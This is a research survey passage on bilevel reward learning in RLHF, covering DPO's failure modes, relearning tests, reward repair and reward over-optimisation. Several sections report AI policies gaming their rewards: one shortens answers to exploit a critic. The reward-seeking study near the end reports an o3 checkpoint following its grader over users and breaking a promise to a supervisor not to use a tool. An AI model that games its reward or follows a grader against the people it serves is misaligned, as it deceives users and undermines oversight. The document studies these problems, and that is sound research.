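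The designer normally deploys one model and can test it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds such a test to Safe RLHF. Its algorithm trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then evaluates the finished model on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. With 1,000 replies, a standard deviation of 10 and 95% confidence, the measured average has to be at least about 0.52 below the limit to pass.

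This replaces an average over training runs with a statement about one model's average reply. The confidence bound also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is less reliable when harm is rare and severe. Retraining until a model passes weakens the guarantee further. If every run produced an unsafe model and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass with 64% probability.

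Testing can also change which policy the designer deploys. A good test rejects the reckless policy and accepts the cautious one. Every deployed model then earns a reward of 0, although the runs averaged 0.5 before testing and the moderate policy would earn 0.4. If the outer search did not account for the test, it chose the reward and cost models for a mixture of policies that the designer never deploys. A consistent formulation would treat training, testing and retraining as a single solver and optimise $\Phi$ for that solver.

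Some tasks also need safety during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses people's judgements of harmlessness to estimate how much room remains under each safety limit, and takes steps small enough to stay within a cautious version of that estimate. With high probability, every policy it runs is safe, including the slightly altered ones used to collect feedback.

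### When the solver defines the problem

Because $\Phi$ already describes what the solver produces, ties and short inner runs no longer cause the problems they did in earlier sections. But the result then depends on the solver's settings. Changing the number of rounds, the step size or the starting model changes $\Phi$, and the reward that was best for the old $\Phi$ may be bad for the new one. The reward guarantee limits this dependence only when its tolerance is small compared with the differences in reward that matter.

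In the running example it isn't small enough. Suppose the cost model has missed the harm in answer A, so the limit has no effect, and the solver starts from a model that gives the acceptable answer B 99% of the time. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds with a step size of about 0.01. Each round shifts the log-odds towards A by the step size times the margin, or 0.0001, which adds up to 1 over the run. Ignoring noise, the final policy still answers B about 97% of the time. The reward guarantee holds because no policy in this example can fall short by more than 0.01.

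The outer objective therefore looks excellent, which gives the search little signal to correct the reward. With 1,000,000 rounds and the step size reduced to 0.001, as the theory prescribes, the log-odds would shift by 10. The final policy would then give the harmful answer more than 99% of the time under the same reward and cost limit.

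## Does a closed-form inner solution remove the error?

For one common kind of inner problem, the best policy has a formula, so developers can skip the inner training run. The inner objective has to include a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. For a prompt $s$ and a reply $a$ with reward $r(s,a)$, the inner problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

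The solution multiplies each reply's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\tau}.$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r=\tau\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into

$$\tau\log Z(s)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

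Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The inner gap of any other policy is therefore $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, as used earlier.

### From two levels to one

For a language model, $Z$ is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, avoids it by using the formula backwards. Instead of finding the best policy for a reward, it finds the reward for which a given policy is best:

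$$r(s,a)=h(s,a)+\tau\log Z(s),\qquad h(s,a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Two replies to the same prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares their rewards. If people preferred $a^+$ to $a^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-[h(s,a^+)-h(s,a^-)]}\big).$$

Developers can minimise this directly over the policy, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

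*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example of the inversion. Keeping an engine has a reward of 1 and replacing it has a reward of −0.5. The reference policy keeps it 60% of the time, and $\tau=0.5$. The best policy keeps it 96.8% of the time. Inverting that policy gives rewards of 0.239 and −1.261. Both are too low by 0.761, but the difference between them is still 1.5, and comparisons depend only on that difference.

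Shen and colleagues state that their bilevel problem reduces to DPO when people compare single actions, future rewards have no weight ($\gamma=0$), the policy is a table of separate probabilities, and the regulariser is the KL penalty. A policy then solves the inner problem if and only if the equation for the reward holds, and substituting that equation into the outer loss gives DPO. Even then, people in the bilevel problem compare behaviour from the current policy, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset.

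Under DPO, every policy is optimal for its own implied reward, so the inner gap is zero throughout training and can't be used to tell whether training has succeeded. Any error is in the implied reward. In the running example, with an even-handed reference policy and $\tau=0.01$, exact DPO on the original comparisons gives the acceptable answer B 26.9% of the time, the same as full inner training, so most replies are still harmful even without solver error.

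### Replies that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on replies that appear in the data. Suppose the reference model answers a question vaguely 90% of the time, clearly 5% of the time and dangerously 5% of the time. People compare only vague and clear answers, and prefer the clear one in 90% of comparisons. With $\tau=1$, the loss is lowest when the ratio of clear to vague answers is nine times its reference value, which is one clear answer for every two vague ones. Many policies have that ratio, because the loss doesn't constrain how often they answer dangerously.

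| Policy | Vague | Clear | Dangerous | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.693 |
| Dangerous answers held at 5% | 63.3% | 31.7% | 5% | 0.325 |
| Gradient descent with one score per reply | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.325 |
| Mostly dangerous | 6% | 3% | 91% | 0.325 |

The last three policies fit the comparisons perfectly. Gradient descent with one score per reply raises the clear answer's score and lowers the vague answer's by the same amount. The dangerous answer's score doesn't change, but its probability doubles because the vague answer loses more probability than the clear one gains. The policy therefore violates an outer constraint of at most 5% dangerous answers, which it met before training.

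DPO's shortcut doesn't cause this particular failure. A reward model with one score per reply, trained from zero on the same comparisons, leads to the same 10% once the inner problem is solved exactly. In practice, reinforcement learning differs because it samples replies from the policy as it trains. The dangerous answer then turns up during training, and a reward model that generalises well can give it a low score.

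*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) shows that any policy that solves the two-stage problem exactly also minimises the DPO loss, but that the loss has other minimisers too. Some of these assign probability to replies that the reference policy never produces, which the KL penalty would rule out.

The same thing happens in real networks. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12" from a small Qwen model. They used five correct answers as preferred replies and five incorrect ones as rejected replies, and left out the model's most likely answer. DPO made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. Networks also share parameters between replies, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*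 (2025) found that training on one pair raised the probability of similar replies outside it, which helps if those replies are good.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss enforces little, because exactly the same loss can be derived from an inner problem whose drift penalty covers only the replies in the data. If some reply outside the data has at least as high a reward as every compared reply, the best policy for that problem cuts each compared reply, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its reference probability. Their alternative penalty avoids this result. In a summarisation test, it reduced the drop in probability and performed about as well as DPO.

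*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) adds back the missing part of the penalty. Its hybrid method uses DPO to fit the preference comparisons but estimates the KL divergence from fresh samples of the current policy. On Reddit summaries, the method scored higher than DPO when judged by GPT-4 and stayed closer to the reference policy.

### What the KL weight limits

Even when the penalty covers every reply, it penalises overall drift without limiting any particular harm. Suppose a harmful reply has a reference probability of 0.1% and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 point above everything else. With a penalty weight of $\tau=0.1$, the formula multiplies the reply's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the best policy gives it 96% of the time. At $\tau=1$, the same mistake raises its probability only to about 0.27%. The weight needed to keep the reply rare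 depends on the size of the reward model's error, which the designer doesn't know.

A hard limit on the KL divergence would also allow rare harms. Song and colleagues note that the probability of a single reply can still grow by an exponentially large factor when the divergence is bounded. For example, a limit of 0.01 allows a reply with a reference probability of 0.01% to become nearly 40 times as common. If the designer cares about that reply, an outer constraint on its rate is much more direct.

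With finite data, $\tau$ may not even limit drift on the compared replies. If each pair appears once, with one label, every comparison is unanimous. A flexible enough policy can then keep lowering the DPO loss by pushing the rejected reply towards zero probability, whatever the value of $\tau$. In practice developers stop training before the policy gets that far, so drift is limited partly by the length of training instead of by the penalty. An unregularised reward model has the same weakness, since its score differences grow without limit on such data.

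### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO also assumes that the policy can take any form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when this assumption fails, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. In the example, three replies have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the replies probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1 respectively. Making the first reply more likely therefore makes the second, which is the best, less likely.

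If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, ending close to $\theta=1$ at $\tau=1$. The probability of the best reply falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. A separate reward model doesn't face this conflict because it can score the three replies independently. With unlimited data, even a small share of comparisons with the second reply is enough to find its reward. Optimising the same one-parameter policy against the true rewards gives $\theta\approx-1$, which raises the probability of the best reply to 66% and the average reward to 2.42.

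Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss, so that the policy no longer has to account for every comparison by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% with their method.

But a separate reward model can also limit performance. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the two-stage method with DPO under exact optimisation. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class is limited, the two-stage method is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If the policy class contains the optimum but the reward model is too limited, the order reverses. Their experiments with GPT-2-large, which restricted each model by freezing some of its layers,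 agreed with both predictions.

They expect the policy to be the more common bottleneck. A reward model only has to score finished replies, whereas a policy has to choose each word according to how good the possible continuations will be. This can make a simple reward hard to learn through a policy. In a two-word task where only $k$ of $d$ features determine the reward for the first word, the error of a suitable reward estimator shrinks like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error can't shrink faster than $d/n$. With $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. But that estimator has to search over sets of features, which takes a lot of computation. The error bound for their efficient alternative is too weak to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the lower bound on DPO's error applies. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000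 real comparisons, though, ordinary reward models learned preferences more accurately than DPO.

### Restoring fresh data

Online DPO brings back some of the dependence on the current policy. The model generates new replies during training, a reward model or a person ranks them, and the DPO loss uses the new pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often this happens. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on real user prompts and ranked its replies with a fixed reward model. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several replies to the same prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

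| Method | Updates between refreshes | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Most of the gain came from refreshing the replies at all. Refreshing every ten updates was nearly as good as refreshing after every update, and on mathematics problems even refreshing every 100 updates was enough, with 58.9% accuracy on the Math500 benchmark against 53.7% offline. Every method, including offline DPO, learned from the same reward model, so the experiment tests the value of fresh replies but doesn't compare DPO with and without a reward model.

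Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that the two-stage method and DPO give the same policy if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, and the policy class contains the optimum. They also tested Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO optimiser throughout. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post and trained on the ones that a learned reward model ranked highest and lowest. It beat offline DPO across three random seeds without additional human data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online version barely helped.

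They prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more from the same comparisons. This fits the analysis by Shi and colleagues, and is consistent with another of their results, that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries.

Online DPO still isn't a full bilevel update because, like ordinary refitting, it treats each batch of replies as fixed. Shi and colleagues prove that a special sampling scheme can make the online DPO gradient approximate the gradient of the true regularised objective, provided the implied reward is already close to the true one. The approximation worsens as the rewards get larger. When the policy class is too limited, even this scheme can't always match the two-stage method. If a fixed reward model supplies the rankings, its mistakes also affect how fresh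 replies are ranked.

### A case where both levels are exact

Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, study a bilevel problem in which both levels have formulas. The outer problem chooses a reward so that the policy trained on it assigns the highest likelihood to observed data. In one dimension, let the data have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let the policy produce Gaussian outputs with mean $a$ and variance $b$. The reward for an output is $-u$ times its squared distance from an observed value, and the policy gets an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$. Leaving out constants, the inner objective is

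$$-u\big[(a-\mu)^2+b\big]+\frac{\tau}{2}\log b .$$

It is highest at $a=\mu$ and $b=\tau/(2u)$. The outer likelihood is highest when $b=v$, so the best reward has

$$u=\frac{\tau}{2v}.$$

The penalty on distance should be weaker when the data are noisier. With $v=4$ and $\tau=1$, the right value is $u=0.125$, and using the plain squared distance, $u=1$, would produce outputs with an eighth of the correct variance. In several dimensions, $u$ becomes a matrix equal to $\tau/2$ times the inverse of the data's covariance matrix.

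The result is exact because the paper assumes Gaussian data with a fixed covariance and a mean that is linear in the input, a policy of the same form, and a quadratic reward. If the policy must use the same variance for all dimensions, the best reward is no longer unique, because only the sum of the diagonal entries of the reward's matrix matters. A more flexible policy could behave quite differently when trained on two rewards with the same sum.

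A wrong assumption about the data does more damage. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, with recorded positions of −1 and +1. The formulas use only the mean and variance, so they still solve both levels exactly among Gaussian policies, giving a policy with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner gap is zero, but 38% of the policy's positions are within 0.5 of the centre, where no driver went, and its most likely position is the centre itself, where it hits the obstacle.

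## Does a learned reward still work when a policy is trained on it longer or afresh?

The policy in the obstacle example was already optimal for its reward, so more training would not have steered it away from the obstacle. Training usually stops before a policy is optimal, and further training can change its behaviour a great deal. Good behaviour when training stops is therefore weak evidence about the reward. Relearning is a stronger test. It involves freezing the reward, training a new policy on it from scratch, and checking how that policy behaves.

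### What relearning tests

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) use "sampler" for the policy that trains alongside the reward, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison, and "relearner" for a new policy trained afresh on the final reward. Like any warm-started policy, the sampler depends on earlier versions of the reward as well as the final one. A robot could learn to run under an early version and keep running under the final one, even if the final one would never have taught it to run.

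Developers who only need the sampler can keep it and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward can't be reused, the method is learning a policy and using the reward as a training aid. They point out that developers may want to reuse a reward later, for example with a better training algorithm or a different kind of network.

The bilevel formulation helps to interpret a failed test. If the sampler were the only optimal policy for the final reward, a fully trained relearner would be the same policy. If the two earn different learned returns, the one that earns less has a positive inner gap. If the relearner earns more but behaves worse, the sampler had not finished optimising, and the reward is wrong for behaviour that the sampler never reached. If the relearner earns less, the reward may still have a good optimum but give a new policy too little guidance towards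 it.

### Longer inner runs on HalfCheetah

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is essentially forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. Because they generated the preferences from this reward, using the Bradley-Terry model, they could measure how well each policy really did.

Every reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. Only the sampler's inner budget varied, from 1 million to 8 million training steps in total, or 20,000 to 160,000 per round. Each budget had ten learned rewards, with five relearners trained on each, for a total of 50 relearners.

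With larger budgets, the samplers earned more true reward but the relearners earned less. The paper plots these returns as learning curves and doesn't tabulate the values. Judging the rewards by the samplers would have ranked the budgets in the wrong order.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparison data are the cause. In the 8-million-step run they examined, the segments came overwhelmingly from good running, while those in the 1-million-step data were spread much more evenly from poor to good. Pairs are drawn at random, so if half of all segments show poor running, about 1,000 of the 2,000 comparisons set a poor segment against a good one. If 5% do, the number falls to about 190, and at 1% to about 40. With so few of these comparisons, the reward model has little evidence about the difference between stumbling and running, and a new policy starts by stumbling. This is still a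 hypothesis, and mixing early segments back into the 8-million-step data would test it directly.

A better inner solver can thus make the learned reward worse, because the policy also produces the data for the next reward. The bilevel objective scores the reward only on the behaviour of the policy trained on it, so a perfect inner solver would supply no examples of bad behaviour. A new policy trained from scratch on the same reward needs the reward to have been fitted to such examples, even though the original policy does not. The guarantees in earlier sections leave this effect out because they hold the reward fixed, and for a fixed reward a smaller inner gap brings the policy closer to what the theory assumes.

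Short inner runs have the opposite problem, truncation bias, in which the outer search picks a reward that suits undertrained policies. A designer may avoid both problems by training the sampler for a long time while keeping comparisons from every stage of training.

A reward model can sometimes be good enough to train a skilled policy even if its own training data contains only unskilled behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline that froze the reward model after a pretraining phase and kept training the policy on it. In HalfCheetah and the other robot tasks, the reward model was frozen when random exploration ended. The resulting policies matched ones trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah. In Absent Supervisor, the same baseline led to reward hacking and collapse. The HalfCheetah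 result fits the hypothesis about data, but this reward model learned from numerical rewards, which carry more information than comparisons. HalfCheetah's reward is also close to linear, so a model can extrapolate it from clumsy movements to fast running.

Unlike the robot, a new language model policy normally starts from a pretrained model that already writes sensible replies, and the first comparisons usually come from that model. Guiding a new policy should therefore be less of a problem, as long as developers keep those comparisons. A pipeline that refits the reward only on recent replies could still recreate the imbalance.

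### Grid worlds and averaged rewards

In a simpler setting, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner, McKinney and colleagues found that longer sampler training did not significantly hurt the relearners. However, the learned reward drifted away from the true one after 400,000 steps, according to EPIC, a distance measure that ignores differences in scale and shaping. They suggest that on a small grid the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails, which would rule out a gradual decline.

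The test also differed in that the relearner's policy on the grids was computed directly from the reward instead of trained. A policy computed this way doesn't depend on how well the reward guides learning, so if poor guidance caused the HalfCheetah failures, the same failures could not have appeared on the grids.

The learned reward can still have a wrong optimum, as it did on another grid, which had two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the data contained little information about the outside room, and the reward network sometimes scored an outside cell higher than any inside cell. Over 20 seeds, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

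Averaging five reward networks fixed this, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The networks rarely make the same mistake in the same cell. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging five networks reduces the error to about 45% of a single network's. Errors that all five share, such as those from a misleading set of labels, would remain. The samplers performed about equally well with one network or five, so the improvement showed up only in relearning.

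### Repaired rewards

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward that a person has written and learn a correction to add to it. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the corrected reward.
2. Collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy.
3. Refit the correction. Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method prefers to lower the reward of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

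They tested it on four tasks with known reward hacking, using simulated preferences. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the original reward prioritised the cost of treatment over the patient's health.

Citing McKinney and colleagues, they then trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, with three random seeds. All three rewards again produced near-optimal behaviour. Next they trained for far more steps than they had used during repair. Performance held steady in traffic control and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in glucose monitoring. As with HalfCheetah, the paper plots these returns without listing them. With only three seeds, even if each new policy had a 60% chance of failing, all three would still succeed about 6% of the time.

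Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during repair. This makes the inner training budget part of the reward's specification. Steps are a poor measure of that budget, because a better algorithm optimises the policy further in the same number of steps. A designer who has checked an outer constraint at one budget would therefore have to check it again after any change to the training method.

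These rewards probably held up better than the HalfCheetah ones because the designer's original reward gives some guidance everywhere, and because every comparison includes the reference policy, so the data can't consist entirely of the best behaviour. Other experiments in the same paper fit this explanation. A randomly initialised reference policy worked almost as well as a sensible one, whereas repairing a reward in a small grid world did not produce near-optimal behaviour when the starting reward was a random network.

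The paper also proves a guarantee that depends on the inner solver. If the optimal policy for the corrected reward is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This is because the data already include comparisons of that policy with the reference, and the new reward agrees with every label. Since the policy is optimal for the new reward, none of its behaviour ranks below the reference's under that reward. The labels imply the same ranking under the true reward.

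This requires error-free labels that cover everything either policy might do. It also requires exact optimisation, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge their training doesn't guarantee. If training stops early, the comparisons cover only an unfinished policy, and a longer run can produce behaviour that nobody has judged. This may have happened in glucose monitoring.

None of this involved a language model. The closest equivalent with language models would be to repair a rule-based grader by comparing a trained model's replies with those of its starting model. Covering everything that either model might write would be harder with longer replies.

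### Small reward errors and large regret

Regret is how far a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. Let $J$ be the return under the true reward, $\hat J$ the return under the learned one, and $\pi^\circ$ the policy with the highest true return. Adding and subtracting terms gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\text{regret}(\pi)\;\le\;\underbrace{J(\pi^\circ)-\hat J(\pi^\circ)}_{\text{best policy underrated}}\;+\;\text{inner gap}(\pi)\;+\;\underbrace{\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)}_{\text{returned policy overrated}} .$$

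Training shrinks the inner gap, but it also pushes the policy towards behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly. Reward over-optimisation begins when the true return falls while the learned return keeps rising.

Suppose the acceptable answer B in the running example is really worth 1 more than the harmful answer A. A policy that always answers B has an inner gap of 0.01 but no regret. Full training on the learned reward leads to a regret of 1.

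A learned reward with low average error can still greatly overrate a policy trained on it. Suppose one harmful reply makes up 0.1% of the replies in the data and its score is 5 points too high, while every other score is exact. The average error is 0.005 points. At most 0.2% of randomly drawn comparisons include the harmful reply, so the reward model could still predict the other 99.8% as well as the true reward does. If the error gives that reply the highest score, the policy that maximises the learned reward gives it every time and is overrated by 5 points. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of mathematical work on such questions, lists a paper whose title describes this problem, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

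A low average error is enough to limit regret if the data cover every possible reply. If each reply makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, an average error of $\varepsilon$ limits the error on any single reply to $\varepsilon/p$, and the regret of a policy that is optimal for the learned reward to $2\varepsilon/p$. With $p=0.001$, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires an average error of 0.00005, a hundred times smaller than in the example. For a language model, $p$ is practically zero, so the same guarantee would require an average error of practically zero.

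A penalty for drifting from the starting model can replace full coverage. If the data come from the starting model and the learned scores span a range $w$, the best policy under the penalty makes no reply more than $e^{w/\tau}$ times as likely as the starting model does, where $\tau$ is the penalty weight. The average error on the policy's replies is then at most $\varepsilon e^{w/\tau}$. When $w=2$, the factor $e^{w/\tau}$ is 7.4 at $\tau=1$ and about 485 million at $\tau=0.1$, so the guarantee is useful only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to the starting model.

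The numerical distance between two rewards is also a poor guide. According to the same overview, two rewards can be arbitrarily close and rank all policies in opposite orders, or arbitrarily far apart and rank them identically. The margins of 0.01 and −0.01 in the running example illustrate the first case.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a learned reward that was wrong but still trained good policies. The agent had to reach a goal block, which its body hid from view on arrival. The reward had learned to treat the absence of a visible block as success, so it gave the full reward to a hand-made scene with no block in it. When a second block was added to the environment, the reward's outputs were far off, yet new policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The paper notes that this would no longer hold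 if the agent could reach an object that removed the blocks. Inspecting a reward can reveal a strange rule, but it is usually necessary to train a policy on the reward to find out what behaviour the rule produces.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of reward repair that deliberately explores where it is uncertain. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the true return is a linear function of known features and that the algorithm can find the best policy for any reward.

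The constants in the bound are large. One of them, the inverse of the Bradley-Terry curve's slope at its flattest point, was about 405 even in toy problems with six states. In those problems the researchers also had to assume much less uncertainty than the theorem prescribes, because otherwise the algorithm might never have ruled out any of the 729 candidate policies. Their main experiments leave out the extra exploration, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

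### Over-optimisation in language models

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured over-optimisation across four rounds of collecting preferences, refitting the reward and training the policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In place of human judges, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled replies to 1,000 instructions per round.

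In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting model passed about 200. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its weight was 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, but every design still showed some over-optimisation.

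Restarting the policy each round was the most robust choice. It makes every round a relearning test, because each new reward trains a policy that has not seen the earlier ones. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost randomness, since after long training the policy no longer tried enough different replies to benefit from a better reward. The reverse happened in HalfCheetah, where the old policies did well and the new ones failed. In both cases the old policy's performance depended on its training history as well as the current reward.

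The study is also relevant to the hypothesis about concentrated data. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than using only the latest, but by the fourth round it also used about four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total amount of data constant while drawing from all rounds, the result was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons. Most of the benefit apparently came from having more data rather than from covering earlier behaviour.

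Averaging the reward models from successive rounds brought no significant gain when the reward models were small, and helped more when they were larger. The averaged models had learned from different policies' replies, unlike the five networks in the two-room grid. The study does not establish how far its results apply to human judges and much larger models. It also measures average quality, which could stay high even if rare harmful replies became more common.

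Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested a frozen reward on mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. Their reward was a critic, a network that had learned during an earlier training run to predict whether an answer would turn out correct. There was no drift penalty. They compared three ways of using its score:

| Reward | Result of continued training |
|---|---|
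| Raw score | Answers 73% shorter within 100 steps |
| Score corrected for answer length | Accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, reached 29.2%, then declined |
| Corrected score turned into pass or fail | No collapse in three runs of 310 to 378 steps |

For comparison, training on verified answers peaked at 25.0% on the same contest. The critic tended to score shorter answers higher even when they were no more correct, and the policy exploited that. With a pass-or-fail reward, raising a score that already passes does not increase the reward.

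Ordinary accuracy checks would have given little warning of the exploitation. In one run with the continuous score, the critic's AUC (the probability that it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one) fell by only 0.010 per 100 steps while the policy was exploiting the critic.

The pass-or-fail version's stability is encouraging, but this was a fairly weak test. In one run, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose only from 40.0% to 41.1% in 300 steps, compared with 41.8% using verified answers. The policy and the critic also came from the same earlier run, so a policy with a different history, or a much longer run, could still reach errors that this one did not.

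### Policies that follow the grader

Relearning trains a new policy on the same reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead start from an existing policy and change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards.

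To test whether a model follows the preferences of the grader or those of the users or developers, the researchers train two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as articles and memos. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and the users or developers prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. If the copies' coding styles differ in the direction of the grader's preference, the model is following the grader.

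They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favoured the grader more than the early ones did, whether the conflict was with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of those three, the balance changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and mixed on some others.

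A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes an example without any invented documents. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The document training could have had side effects, although Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations for the trend and found none adequate. When they deliberately trained models to please a particular authority, their method usually identified the right one, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also didn't vary the grader during training, so the study can't show whether a more accurate grader would have produced less reward-seeking.

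Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents also said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and less often when they said it rewarded honesty.

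If a designer's outer constraint is honesty, the late checkpoint would look like the better model in an evaluation where it predicts that honesty will be rewarded. Earlier sections assumed that a policy changes only when someone retrains it on a different reward, but this one can break the constraint without retraining, as soon as it predicts that the grader rewards something else.

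## What happens when the inner problem is a contest between models, as in debate?

A policy that does whatever its grader rewards is only as trustworthy as the grader, and a fixed grader may not keep up as the policy improves. Several proposals therefore train a second model to expose the policy's mistakes. The inner problem is then a contest between two policies, and its solution is an equilibrium.

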